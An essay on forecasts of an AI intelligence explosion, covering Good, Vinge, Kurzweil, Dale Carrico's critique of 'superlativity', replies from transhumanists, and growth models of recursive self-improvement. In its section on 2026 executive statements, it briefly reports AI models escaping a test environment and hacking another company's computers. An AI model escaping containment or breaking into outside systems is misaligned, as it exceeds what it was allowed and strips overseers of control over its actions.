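# Superlativity and measured forecasting: the criticism of confident predictions of an AI intelligence explosion

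## What is an intelligence explosion, and what does a forecast of one say?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical runaway rise in the abilities of artificial intelligence (AI). It would happen if AI systems did the research that produces their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and that process kept speeding up. The idea dates from the early 1960s and still influences much forecasting, because many people who expect human-level machines soon also expect far more capable ones shortly afterwards. Some of these forecasters sound very sure. Dale Carrico, a critic of futurist writing, coined the term "superlativity" for talk that inflates real technical change into a promise or threat of transcendence, and the intelligence explosion is his leading example.

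### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

The British statistician I. J. Good named the intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one such activity, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". He added that people would never need to invent anything again, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

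Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once an ultraintelligent machine existed, but he thought it only "more probable than not" that such a machine would be built in the twentieth century. He also thought it "fairly probable" that if people could build a machine of ordinary human intellect, they could build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. He answered an objection from a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one for fear of losing its job. Good replied that the machine could still improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment. He did not estimate how long each round of redesign would take. His argument makes it plausible that machines could keep improving without people, but whether each round would be faster than the last depends on how hard the next improvement is to find.

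Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science fiction writer, wrote in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He gave dates because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. Vinge based this range largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. The forecast covered AI, computer networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, and biological enhancement of the human brain. Once greater-than-human intelligence arrived, he thought, the old rules might disappear "in the blink of an eye". He called this event the Singularity, a point at which existing models of the world stop working.

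Vinge also allowed that an intelligence explosion might never happen. If brains compute far more than most researchers believed, or if engineers could not automate the design of increasingly complex hardware, hardware progress would level off before an explosion began. People who quote his predicted date range tend to omit this passage.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil uses the word "Singularity" differently, to mean a merger in which people connect their brains to computers and multiply their intelligence millions of times over. He insists that the term is a metaphor and that rates of change will stay finite. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, predicted that by the end of the 2020s computers would pass a Turing test, meaning that they could converse by text so well that nobody could tell them from a person. Kurzweil (2024), in *The Singularity is Nearer*, held to 2029 for the test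 and to about 2045 for the Singularity.

AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs Kurzweil's 2045 forecast as a combination of extrapolated hardware trends and a guess about how much machine computation it would take to disrupt human society. Kurzweil has decades of price data for the hardware, and he calculates that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power when he wrote his later book as it had in 2005. Nobody has comparable data on how much computation it would take to transform society, so a reader can fully accept his price curve and still have no view about 2045.

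### Four claims that travel together

The word "singularity" has loosened further since. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that the singularity was already under way and that it had no single decisive tipping point, which is a long way from Vinge's blink of an eye. It is easier to drop the word and ask which of these claims a speaker is making:

1. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most cognitive or economically valuable work, is possible.
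2. AGI will arrive by a given date.
3. Once AGI arrives, self-improvement will be fast.
4. The result will be something close to unlimited power.

Many people believe that AGI is possible but reject any near date. Vinge described a 1992 workshop at Thinking Machines Corporation, a computer maker, where participants generally agreed that minds can exist in something other than biological tissue but disagreed about hardware. Most thought computers would match the brain's power in ten to forty years. A minority thought the largest computers of the day were already within a factor of a thousand of it. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than usually estimated, in which case the computers of 1992 could have been ten billion times less powerful than the brain. Someone with that last view could believe AGI is possible and still find a date of 2030 absurd.

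Someone can also consistently expect AGI by 2030 and doubt that an intelligence explosion will follow. Research needs computers, data and time for experiments as well as clever thinking, so an automated researcher might speed up progress only modestly. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), writing from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, distinguished human-level AI from the explosion itself, which they described as a chain of events leading "fairly rapidly" from human-level AI to systems far more capable than humanity as a whole.

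An intelligence explosion can be fast and still have limits. A system that doubled in ability every month for a year and then levelled off would end the year about four thousand times more capable on whatever scale applied, and most people would call that an explosion. It might still have to wait for the results of a clinical trial or for a power station to be built. Good wrote only that machines would leave human intelligence far behind. Kurzweil went much further in 2005, when he wrote that machines would augment their own capacities "without limit" and that intelligence would eventually fill the universe, perhaps even getting round the speed of light. But he used "without limit" loosely, because he included a limit on the acceleration in the same list of principles. He wrote that it continues until intelligence has organised the nearby matter and energy for computation about as well as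 physics allows, and that intelligence then has to spread outwards.

A person can also think that AGI is a century away but that, if it ever came, an intelligence explosion would follow within weeks. Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow the first ultraintelligent machine is conditional in the same way, so the absence of such a machine in the twentieth century does not refute it.

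For example, suppose someone is 95% sure that AGI is possible. If it is possible, she gives it a 50% chance of arriving by 2035. If it arrives by then, she gives fast self-improvement a 40% chance, and if that happens, she gives near-unlimited power a 10% chance. Multiplying these invented numbers, she puts about 19% on AGI by 2035 with fast self-improvement and about 2% on all four claims being true. If asked whether she "believes in the singularity", she could honestly answer yes or no, depending on which of these claims she takes the phrase to include.

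### Timeline and takeoff speed

Forecasters use "timeline" to mean a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of capability, and "takeoff speed" to mean how fast capability rises once AI can do most AI research.

Kurzweil made the bolder forecast about the date, but Vinge predicted a faster takeoff. Vinge gave a 25-year window for the first superhuman intelligence and expected a new era to follow within perhaps "a month or two (or a day or two)". Kurzweil gave exact years, 2029 and 2045, and the sixteen years between them imply a much more gradual rise. The comparison is rough, because his 2029 date is for a machine passing a Turing test, which it could do without being able to do AI research.

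Two people can forecast the same date for superintelligence, AI far better than the best people at nearly all cognitive tasks, and still disagree about how it will arrive. Suppose both expect it in 2040, but one expects AGI in 2039 and a takeoff of one year, while the other expects AGI in 2030 and a takeoff of ten years. Governments and companies would have a decade to watch the technology and respond to it during the slower takeoff, but only a year during the faster one. The two forecasts can also be checked at different times. If AGI hasn't arrived by 2035, the forecast of AGI in 2030 is already off by at least five years, while the forecast of AGI in 2039 could still be right.

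### Reading a probability distribution over dates

Forecasters can state a timeline better by spreading 100% of probability over all possible dates, including "never", than by giving a single year, which leaves out how unsure they are. The table shows an invented forecast for AGI, made at the end of 2026.

| Period | Chance in each year | Total chance by the end of the period |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 2% | 2% |
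| 2028 | 5% | 7% |
| 2029 | 8% | 15% |
| 2030 | 9% | 24% |
| 2031 | 7% | 31% |
| 2032 | 6% | 37% |
| 2033 | 5% | 42% |
| 2034 | 4% | 46% |
| 2035 | 4% | 50% |
| 2036–2045 | 2.5% | 75% |
| 2046–2060 | 1% | 90% |
| After 2060, or never | | 100% |

The right-hand column gives the percentiles. The running total passes 10% during 2029, so 2029 is the 10th percentile, and the forecaster thinks there is about a one in ten chance that AGI arrives that early. The total reaches 50% at the end of 2035, which is the median, so she thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived by then. It reaches 90% at the end of 2060, the 90th percentile. She would be about as surprised if AGI had still not arrived by then as if it arrived before 2029.

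The 10th percentile for AGI's arrival is six years before the median, and the 90th is twenty-five years after it. Statisticians call this asymmetry a long right tail. Forecasts of new technology usually have one, because the technology cannot arrive earlier than today but can be late by any amount.

The tail is also why the most likely year and the median differ. The most likely single year in the table is 2030, with 9%. The probability in later decades is spread too thinly for any one year to match that, but it still counts toward the median. Only 24% of the probability falls in 2030 or before, and the total does not reach half until 2035. In a symmetrical forecast with one peak, the two dates would be the same. Here, the forecaster can consistently think that 2030 is the most likely year for AGI and be 76% confident that AGI will not come by then. If any of the last 10% stands for "never",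 the forecast has no average date, which is one reason to quote medians.

Suppose 2030 ends without AGI and the forecaster has learned nothing else. She removes the years that have passed and scales up the remaining probabilities. Half of the remaining 76 points is 38, and the running total from 2031 onwards reaches 38 during 2040. Her median has moved five years later, although she has not changed her mind about anything. A timeline that moves later is therefore weak evidence by itself that the original forecast was bad.

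Few people fill in a table like this year by year. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked each researcher for three points, such as the years by which they thought a milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being reached. The paper then fits a smooth curve to each researcher's points and averages the curves.

### The milestones

A distribution means little until the forecaster says what is supposed to happen on the date. Five milestones recur in this debate:

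- AGI. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND, use the term mainly for systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of fields. Other writers draw the line elsewhere.
- High-level machine intelligence. Grace and colleagues use this name for the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.
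- Full automation of labor. In the same survey, this is the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.
- Superhuman AI Researcher. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses this name for AI that can take over AI research.
- Superintelligence, in the sense given above: AI far better than the best people at nearly all cognitive tasks.

The forecast date depends on the milestone, because some milestones require more skill or a wider range of tasks than others. Doing "most" work is easier than doing "every" task, and an AI could take over AI research while still being unable to do plumbing.

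The wording of a question can change the forecast date even when the thresholds look the same. In a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, researchers' combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047, but a 50% chance of full automation of labor only by 2116. The two dates should be close, since machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. Grace and colleagues could not explain the 69-year gap. They raise the possibility that respondents took the question about occupations to be about when employers would adopt the machines, although it told them to consider feasibility, not adoption. This misreading is easy to make, as even Sarma and colleagues describe full automation of labor as requiring economic deployment.

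## What is superlativity, and what did Dale Carrico object to?

Dale Carrico taught rhetoric at the University of California, Berkeley, and kept a blog called Amor Mundi ("love of the world"), after the motto of the political theorist Hannah Arendt. He wrote mostly against transhumanists, who hope to use technology to extend human lives and abilities far beyond their present limits. In Amor Mundi's *The Technodevelopmental Quartet* (2007), he described himself as a rhetorician trained in philosophy and critical theory, a democratic socialist, a cheerful atheist and a geek. He mainly asked why people find grand technological forecasts attractive and who gains from them, and less often whether the forecasts would come true.

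### God's attributes in technical dress

Theologians traditionally describe God as all-knowing, all-powerful and perfectly good. Carrico (2007), in *A Superlative Schema of Critiques of Transcendentalized Technology*, argued that futurists had turned these attributes into promises about what technology would deliver. Each promise has an ordinary counterpart that people already work on and argue about.

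| Divine attribute | Superlative promise | Ordinary counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Omniscience | Superintelligence | Well-supported knowledge |
| Omnipotence | Superlongevity, or lives of indefinite length | Healthcare that people freely consent to |
| Omnibenevolence | Superabundance, or plenty for everyone | Shared wealth |

Carrico argued that talk of superintelligence gets its emotional appeal from the idea of God and its practical sense from everyday work on knowledge and software. He added that theologians had never reconciled the divine attributes. For example, a being that can do anything seems unable to know in advance everything it will do.

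He granted that no technology could literally deliver omniscience or omnipotence, so this puzzle counts only against forecasts of unlimited power. Good's ultraintelligent machine involves no contradiction. The pairings are also rather loose, since a very long life is not much like omnipotence. By 2013 Carrico had replaced superlongevity with "supercapacitation", a general enlargement of human powers.

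### The five charges

In November 2007 Carrico summarised his critique in an article for IEET, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, where he was then a fellow. He accused superlative talk of five things:

1. It is unrealistic and sensational, in ways that derange urgent public debate about science and technology.
2. It inflames irrational fears and fantasies about human power.
3. It encourages faith-based groups and identity politics that harm their members psychologically and weaken democracy.
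4. It spreads elitist, alarmist, escapist and reductionist attitudes that suit powerful interests, whatever the speaker's own politics.
5. It shows in extreme form how irrational and authoritarian mainstream talk of "global development" and "technoscientific progress" already is.

The P2P Foundation's *The necessary critique of transhumanism* reprints a passage that gives more detail on the second and fourth charges. According to the passage, disruptive change makes some people panic because they feel helpless and makes others greedy because they feel all-powerful. People who claim special knowledge of "accelerating" technology can then use that claim to bypass democratic debate. Carrico thought small groups of enthusiasts were worth criticising partly because he believed most modern reactionary movements had started small.

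Only the word "unrealistic", in the first charge, is about whether a forecast will come true. The other objections are about politics, psychology and quasi-religion, and they could all apply to an accurate forecast. Someone who correctly predicted the atomic bomb in the 1930s would also have stirred up fantasies of power and suited military interests. A dull forecast that inspires no movement can just as easily be wrong.

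### His arguments about evidence

Carrico did make arguments about evidence elsewhere. On his blog, Amor Mundi, in 2009, he told a transhumanist reader that scientists outside the movement did not take Kurzweil and similar authors seriously, at least on their most ambitious claims, and that citation indexes would confirm this. He wrote that people who make extraordinary claims have to persuade sceptics with evidence that meets ordinary scientific standards.

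That is a reasonable demand, and at the time it counted against anyone who presented a date for superintelligence as settled science. But anyone who appeals to expert opinion has to take account of changes in it. The AI researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2023 gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence before mid-century. Researchers can be wrong about this, and the survey is not evidence for immortality, but nobody can now dismiss human-level AI as an idea from outside the field.

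Carrico also pointed out that champions of AI had repeatedly expected it soon and had always been disappointed. This record is fair evidence against the next confidently predicted date, but it cannot show whether AI will arrive late or never, since early forecasts would fail in both cases.

Carrico's most confident claim was that "mind uploading", the transfer of a person's mind into a computer, was impossible. In Amor Mundi's *miniscule probabilities* (2008), he insisted that calling it merely improbable missed his point. He argued that a person's consciousness is a process in one particular living brain. A commenter objected that artificial minds able to match most human intellectual feats would transform society whatever one thinks about personal identity. Carrico replied that nobody denied that large changes were coming, and he set aside as "another question" whether some quite different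 material could support consciousness. Whether he was right about human-level AI mattered to him about as much as which of two science fiction novels looked more entertaining.

The commenter's objection is a good one, because an AI system that takes over AI research does not have to be conscious or a copy of anybody. Even if Carrico is entirely right about uploading, that has no bearing on the date of AGI. He said in 2009 that his dispute with superlative futurists "isn't a question of 'predictions'", and he refused to argue with them about timelines.

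### Technologies, progress and Moore's law

In *Futurological Discourses and Posthuman Terrains*, Carrico (2013) drew two distinctions that matter more for forecasting. One is between particular technologies and "technology" as a single advancing thing. He thought that only particular tools and techniques exist, some speeding up while others stall or disappear, so it made no sense to say that technology as a whole accelerates.

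This is a strong objection to anyone who infers general acceleration from a price curve for computer chips. It is much weaker against an intelligence explosion of the kind Good described, which requires acceleration in only one field, AI design. Carrico accepted that individual research programmes can accelerate, at least for a while.

Carrico also distinguished progress from destiny. Progress is always toward some end, and people can disagree about ends. Teaching that raises exam scores, for example, is an improvement to people who want high scores but a loss to those who would rather have pupils learn to think critically. People who talk of destiny ignore this disagreement and treat the outcome as bound to happen. They also ignore the funding, testing, regulation and maintenance that new technology depends on, any of which can fail. Carrico listed earlier promises of this kind, including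 nuclear electricity "too cheap to meter" and the paperless office.

Carrico's main example of belief in destiny was futurists' use of Moore's law. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chipmaker Intel, had observed that the number of transistors on a chip doubled roughly every two years. Carrico called the law a "destiny engine". According to him, futurists reason that because chips keep improving, AI must eventually appear, then AI equal to a person, then superhuman AI, whether or not AI's advocates understand what intelligence is.

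Carrico made his opponents' views sound simpler than they were. Vinge, for example, had allowed that hardware might level off first. But Carrico was right that the inference lacks a step. Someone still has to show that more computation, used in some specified way, produces more intelligence.

### The pile of sand

In the same essay, Carrico came close to making a forecast. He wrote that if the assumptions of AI's advocates were as wrongheaded as they seemed, people should no more expect Moore's law to produce a superintelligent AI "any time soon" than expect one from "an accumulating pile of sand or even of abacuses". He thought their idea of intelligence was too narrow because it left out the intuitive, social and bodily sides, and he described the brain as more like a gland than a computer.

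Thirteen years later there is still no superintelligence, so Carrico was right if "any time soon" meant within ten years. But his claim is hard to score because he gave no date or probability, and the sentence begins with "if".

His comparison has held up less well than his prediction. A pile of sand gains no intellectual ability as it grows, but AI developers have used growing amounts of computation to build systems that do hard intellectual work. In *AI singularity explained*, a July 2026 article in the Indian newspaper Business Standard, Shivam reports that Anthropic's model Fable 5 had just helped produce a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a mathematical problem open for decades. He also cites the research organisation METR, which measures the length of a task by how long a human expert would need. The length of task that AI agents could complete at least half the time rose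 from about four minutes in March 2024 to roughly twelve hours by early 2026. Developers made this progress without settling what intelligence is or giving the systems a body.

Carrico could fairly reply that Moore's law did not do this by itself. People designed the training methods, collected the data and paid for the data centres, and they might have done otherwise, so his objection to destiny still holds on that point. But he can no longer claim that hoping to get general intellectual ability out of computation was as baseless as hoping to get it out of sand. Someone who had given superintelligence by 2026 a 3% or 5% chance would have been just as right about the outcome as Carrico, and would have had much less to revise since.

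None of this progress bears on his political charges, which he never rested on AI failing.

### From "this resembles religion" to "this is mistaken"

The comparison with religion does not by itself refute a forecast, though critics often use it as if it did. Suppose somebody gives a forecast a 20% chance of being right and then learns that a devoted movement has grown up around it. If such movements form around 80% of false forecasts of this kind and 40% of true ones, she should lower her estimate to about 11%. If they form equally often around both, she should leave it at 20%. These numbers are invented, and Carrico offered no real ones. It is quite possible that a true forecast of enormous change would attract as many believers as a false one.

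The resemblance is a better guide to where mistakes are likely. People who long for an outcome tend to examine the evidence for it less strictly, and people who dread one can do the same. That is a reason to check their arguments more carefully, but it doesn't show that the arguments are wrong.

In an August 2009 post on Amor Mundi, Carrico wrote that he objected to religiosity only when it pretended to be science. A critic who applies that test has to show from the evidence that a given claim lacks scientific support. Carrico often called his opponents "Robot Cultists" instead of doing this. A writer in The New Atlantis thought one of his attacks on transhumanism was otherwise "pretty much spot-on", but called the name ill-advised and the comparison with cults mostly wrong.

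### Prisco, Anissimov and Cannon

Giulio Prisco, an Italian transhumanist, answered in 2007 with a "Defense of Superlativity", which Carrico quoted at length in his IEET article. Prisco assumed that nothing is supernatural. He argued that bodies and minds are therefore machines and that a person is the information in their brain, so engineers should one day be able to move that information into something that lasts longer. He expected this to happen by the end of the century or in the next one, too late for himself. He had signed up to have his body frozen after death because he thought any chance was better than none.

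Carrico complained, with some justification, that Prisco had not addressed any of the five charges. He also attacked Prisco's reasoning, arguing that many things that are not supernatural, such as organisms and weather systems, are not machines either, because a machine is something that somebody devised. He added that information always exists in some material, so it is unclear what "moving" a self would involve. These are good reasons to doubt that uploading follows from a rejection of the supernatural, but they do not show that uploading is impossible. Prisco had argued only that it could be done in principle, and he had given a distant and uncertain date.

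Michael Anissimov, another transhumanist writer, accepted the description but rejected the criticism. He wrote that superlongevity, superintelligence and superabundance were "a perfect summary of what we want and need". He thought them "seemingly inevitable" if civilisation kept progressing and avoided both self-destruction and a global fundamentalist dictatorship, although he saw no guarantee that they would come in his lifetime. Those conditions greatly weaken the claim of inevitability, but "seemingly inevitable" is still a clear example of what Carrico meant by destiny.

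In his August 2009 post, Carrico answered Anissimov that these were not really goals, because people who held them did nothing differently except signal that they belonged to a group. He argued that the three aims either just meant better medicine, software and manufacturing, which everybody already supported, or meant something else that had nothing to do with actual science.

This leaves out a third possibility, that people might organise real research around an aim far beyond current practice. When Carrico was writing, he could say that the groups devoted to superintelligence had no serious grant money and no citations in serious journals. By 2026 the head of OpenAI was saying publicly that AI could be doing a "significant fraction" of his company's research by March 2028. He may miss that date, but his company can hire and spend to meet it, which makes it a goal in the ordinary sense.

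Lincoln Cannon, a religious transhumanist, agreed with Carrico that superlativity was nonsensical and did practical harm, but denied that transhumanism depends on it. In *Non-Superlative Religious Ideologies*, Cannon (2009) pointed out that some theologies describe gods who go on learning and growing, so criticism of absolute perfection does not apply to them. Similarly, a transhumanist can hope for much longer lives and much greater knowledge without expecting either to become infinite. Cannon also defended the religious attitude itself, which he thought would keep people going where "eloquent moderation" would not. A year earlier, in *A Non-Superlative Disagreement on Human Finitude*, Cannon (2008) had directed the charge of faith back at Carrico. He wrote that he had experienced neither absolute finitude nor absolute infinitude, and that he did not share Carrico's "faith in human finitude".

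Cannon's main point also holds for AI. Carrico's theological comparison hardly applies to a forecast of AGI, or even of a fast takeoff, that doesn't include unlimited power.

### Richard Jones and the physics

Richard Jones, a physicist at the University of Sheffield, made a more testable version of the critique. In *Against Transhumanism*, a short e-book of his collected essays, he calls transhumanism technically wrong, ideologically suspect and damaging to the way people talk about technology. Carrico welcomed the support in *Richard Jones on My Critique of Transhumanist/Singularitarian Futurisms* (Amor Mundi, 2015). He described Jones's technical criticism and his own rhetorical criticism as complementary, and recommended Jones to readers who found Carrico's prose a chore.

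One of Jones's targets was the engineer Eric Drexler's plan for molecular nanotechnology, in which tiny rigid machines would assemble products molecule by molecule. Jones accepted that something of the kind is possible, because living cells already contain working machinery on that scale. But he argued that the physics of very small things works against Drexler's designs, whereas the machinery in cells has evolved to exploit it. He said the plan would be much harder to carry out than its supporters implied, but he did not claim to have proved that it would fail.

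Jones argued that the brain is very unlike a digital computer because it computes with molecules whose behaviour is inherently random. He suggested "only very tentatively" that mind uploading is impossible in principle, but he was sure that nobody alive at the time would be uploaded. This is better forecasting practice than Carrico's flat "impossible", because Jones says how sure he is of each claim. However, his argument is about copying brains, and engineers can build an AI that does research without copying one.

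Prisco (2016), in *Review of 'Against Transhumanism' by Richard Jones*, summarised one chapter as "Carrico minus insults". He agreed that uploading was very unlikely to arrive in time for anyone now living, found Jones's predictions more plausible than Kurzweil's, and told fellow transhumanists that superintelligent AI was not coming soon. But he still defended uploading in principle, writing that if minds need a material with special properties, engineers will have to make a material with those properties.

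Prisco also rejected the charge of determinism, saying that transhumanists make plans, not predictions, and that when they say something "will" happen they are stating an intention. Some of them surely do mean that, but a published date such as Kurzweil's 2029 is hardly just an intention, and even a plan needs an estimate of whether it will work. Prisco described his own way of coping with death as "openly religious", since he hoped that future science would resurrect the dead. He is a counterexample to the view that religious feeling makes people expect superintelligence soon, because he had that feeling but expected superintelligence to take a long time.

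### "We are in the singularity"

By 2026 the heads of the largest AI companies were using the vocabulary that Carrico had mocked when small groups used it. Shivam cites three examples. On 20 May Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that humanity was "in the foothills of the singularity", and called current progress in AI agents a dress rehearsal. On 22 July Elon Musk posted that "we are in the Singularity". Sam Altman said much the same on a podcast three days later. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) quotes him as adding that he had waited for this his whole life and that it would be "hugely positive" for the world. He spoke days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked another company.

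Of these three statements, Musk's fits Carrico's label best. According to Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, he pointed to AI systems that had broken into outside computers and solved open mathematical problems. Those events were real and important, but they do not show that AI is now improving itself beyond anyone's ability to predict or control, which is what "singularity" usually means.

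Altman's forecast is much more modest than his language. His podcast remark presents a real technical change as a kind of fulfilment, as Carrico described. But in a 2025 essay he had written only of a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement, which he distinguished from an AI rewriting its own code without people. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, doubted that Altman believed the singularity had arrived, since Altman expected AI to do a significant fraction of OpenAI's research only by 2028.

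The label fits Hassabis least, since he placed the event in the future. Carrico would probably still have objected to the word "foothills", because it implies that there is such an event ahead and that everyone is moving toward it.

The fourth charge, that such talk serves powerful interests, applies more strongly to these speakers than it did to hobbyists in 2007. Altman, Musk and Hassabis all run companies that gain when investors expect enormous change. But not everyone with a commercial interest in AI talks this way. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* reports that Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that AI runs on, dismissed talk of the singularity as "made up". The article also quotes the scientist and AI critic Gary Marcus, who complained that the executives had not defined the term.

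A shared definition does not end the disagreement, but it can make it one that evidence could settle. In TechCentral's *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun* (2026), two South African experts both chose recursive self-improvement as the test. Steven Boykey Sidley, a partner at an investment firm, thought AI had met it, because Claude would write the next version of Claude with people involved only "at the edges". Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist at Wits University in Johannesburg, thought AI had not.

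### Becker's book and Ćirković's reply

Adam Becker, a science journalist with a background in physics, published the best-known recent attack on this way of thinking, *More Everything Forever* (2025). He argues that humanity's greatest problems are mostly social, that more energy, technology or "intelligence" is unlikely to solve them, and that Silicon Valley's leaders are selling a fantasy. Milan Ćirković, an astronomer in Belgrade, replies in an openly hostile review, *The penalty of Adams* (2026), that Becker defines technology too narrowly. He follows the novelist Ursula Le Guin, who called technology "the active human interface with the material world", and counts social solutions as technology too. That would make Becker's distinction harder to draw, but it gives no reason to think that a superintelligent machine would solve the problems Becker has in mind.

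Ćirković also accuses Becker of contradicting himself. He says Becker calls superintelligent AI an impossible fantasy, yet wants heavy regulation to stop companies from building it. Ćirković sees the same fault in Becker's views on space, where Becker says people are not leaving Earth but warns that attempts to settle space will drain resources from worthier projects.

The second case isn't contradictory, because a doomed project can waste a great deal of money. Becker could also consistently support rules against the harm companies do while pursuing superintelligence. But to justify rules meant to prevent superintelligence itself, a critic has to think it might be possible. Someone who gave it a 5% chance this century could call the confident forecasts absurd and still want precautions, as long as they didn't also call superintelligence impossible.

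## Does self-improvement have to accelerate?

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers set out Good's reasoning as a numbered argument, which makes it easier to see where it could fail. He uses "AI" for a machine of human-level intelligence, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

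1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore, there will be AI++.

Each premise assumes there are no "defeaters", such as a war that stops research or a decision not to build the machines. Chalmers also allows "before long" to mean centuries and "soon after" to mean decades, so the argument could succeed without anything that most people would call an explosion.

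He supports the first premise by pointing out that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers who plan ahead should eventually produce it too. He supports the step to AI+ by arguing that engineers can probably extend whatever method gave them a human-level machine, for instance by using more computation. People dispute both claims, but neither implies acceleration.

The step from AI+ to AI++ is the explosion, and for it Chalmers relies on Good's argument about machines that design better machines. That argument doesn't specify how much better each machine is than the last. If the first AI+ designs a successor 10% more capable than itself, and every later machine does the same, the 49th successor is more than a hundred times as capable as the first AI+. If each percentage gain is instead nine-tenths of the one before (10%, then 9%, then 8.1%), every machine still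 designs a better one, but none is ever 2.7 times as capable as the first.

Chalmers fills this gap with the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring at least proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If it holds, designers improve at least as fast as the next improvement gets harder. He defends the thesis briefly, suggesting that a 10% gain in ability would, if anything, lead to breakthroughs worth much more than 10%. For example, he says the relatively small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was enough to produce a computer instead of nothing of importance.

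David Thorstad (2024) gives two good answers to this in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. First, the example comes from the beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries, so it is weak evidence of what happens after many rounds of improvement. Second, intelligence is different from design ability. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was and still could not have designed a computer. It also isn't clear that the difference in design ability was small. A thesis about what "always" happens needs much more support than this example.

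### A model of the feedback loop

Economists study this kind of question with a model that Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain why growing numbers of researchers had not made economies grow faster. Applied to AI, it is one line:

growth rate of S ∝ R^λ · S^(−β)

S is the level of AI software. Researchers usually measure it by efficiency, so S doubles when a system needs half as much computation to reach the same standard. R is research effort. The exponent λ (lambda), which is at most 1, accounts for duplicated work. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only about 41%. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of S halves the growth rate unless research effort rises to compensate.

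While people do the research, R depends on hiring. Suppose instead that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If the software comes to need half the computation, the company can run twice as many automated researchers, so R rises in proportion to S. Substituting S for R gives a growth rate proportional to S^(λ−β).

Forecasters usually compare λ and β using the ratio r = λ/β, called the returns to research. As software improves, growth speeds up if r is above 1, stays exponential if r is exactly 1 and slows down if r is below 1. Roughly, r is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

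The table gives the times in months for three values of r, assuming that λ = 1 and that the first doubling of software takes six months.

| r | 1st doubling | 5th doubling | 10th doubling | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 6 | 3.4 | 1.7 | 35 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 60 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 12 | 28.5 | 148 |

Ten doublings, which make software about a thousand times more efficient, take just under three years if r is 1.25 and more than twelve years if r is 0.8. The two cases are much closer at the start. The first three doublings take 16 months if r is 1.25 and 22 months if r is 0.8, so a company relying on noisy benchmarks could see an eightfold improvement and still be unsure which case it was in.

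Crossing the threshold makes less practical difference when r is very close to 1. At 1.05 the ten doublings take 52 months, and at 0.95 they take 71. Progress accelerates in the first case and slows in the second, but most people would not call either one an explosion or a stall.

### Infinity and the time each round takes

At r = 1.25, each doubling takes so much less time than the last that infinitely many would fit into about 46 months. Mathematicians call this kind of growth hyperbolic, and they call the point where it becomes infinite a singularity. People who use the equation generally think the curve could fit for a while, until progress reaches some limit. Hardly any of them believe that software will become infinitely good.

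The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that even approaching a singularity is harder than the equation suggests. The equation treats the feedback as continuous, but a company has to design, train and test a new model before it can use it. Ord calls the time this cycle takes the generation time. He shows that if the generation time cannot fall below some minimum, capability cannot become infinite by any particular date, however much each generation adds.

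Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, described in 1985 how the minimum generation time could disappear. If AIs do the research and run on computers that double in speed, and the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, then six months, and so on, with infinitely many doublings within four years. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that anyone could shrink generation times indefinitely. He finds it plausible that growth would instead speed up as automation shortens the loop, settle into a faster exponential, and eventually level off.

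He also points out that S measures efficiency, not intelligence. When S doubles in the model, a company gets twice as many automated researchers, but they are no more intelligent than before. He regards this as a lower bound, because the AI could also work on making itself more intelligent.

The value of r can also change. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the low-level programs that run AI calculations on chips. If those programs already use 50% of a chip's capacity, improvements can at most double their performance. AI could produce a burst of progress on problems like this and then be held back by parts of the work that it cannot speed up. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) raises the possibility that self-improvement would fizzle out because methods of evaluating the results could not scale up fast enough while maintaining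 the required quality.

### Do harder ideas rule out an explosion?

Thorstad, who teaches at Vanderbilt University, grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence. He doubts that their intelligence would then keep growing at an accelerating rate until they were orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He gives five reasons. Two of them, bottlenecks and physical constraints, concern what research needs besides thinking, such as chips and energy. The others are that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, that good ideas get harder to find, and that large gains in computing power have produced only modest gains in performance.

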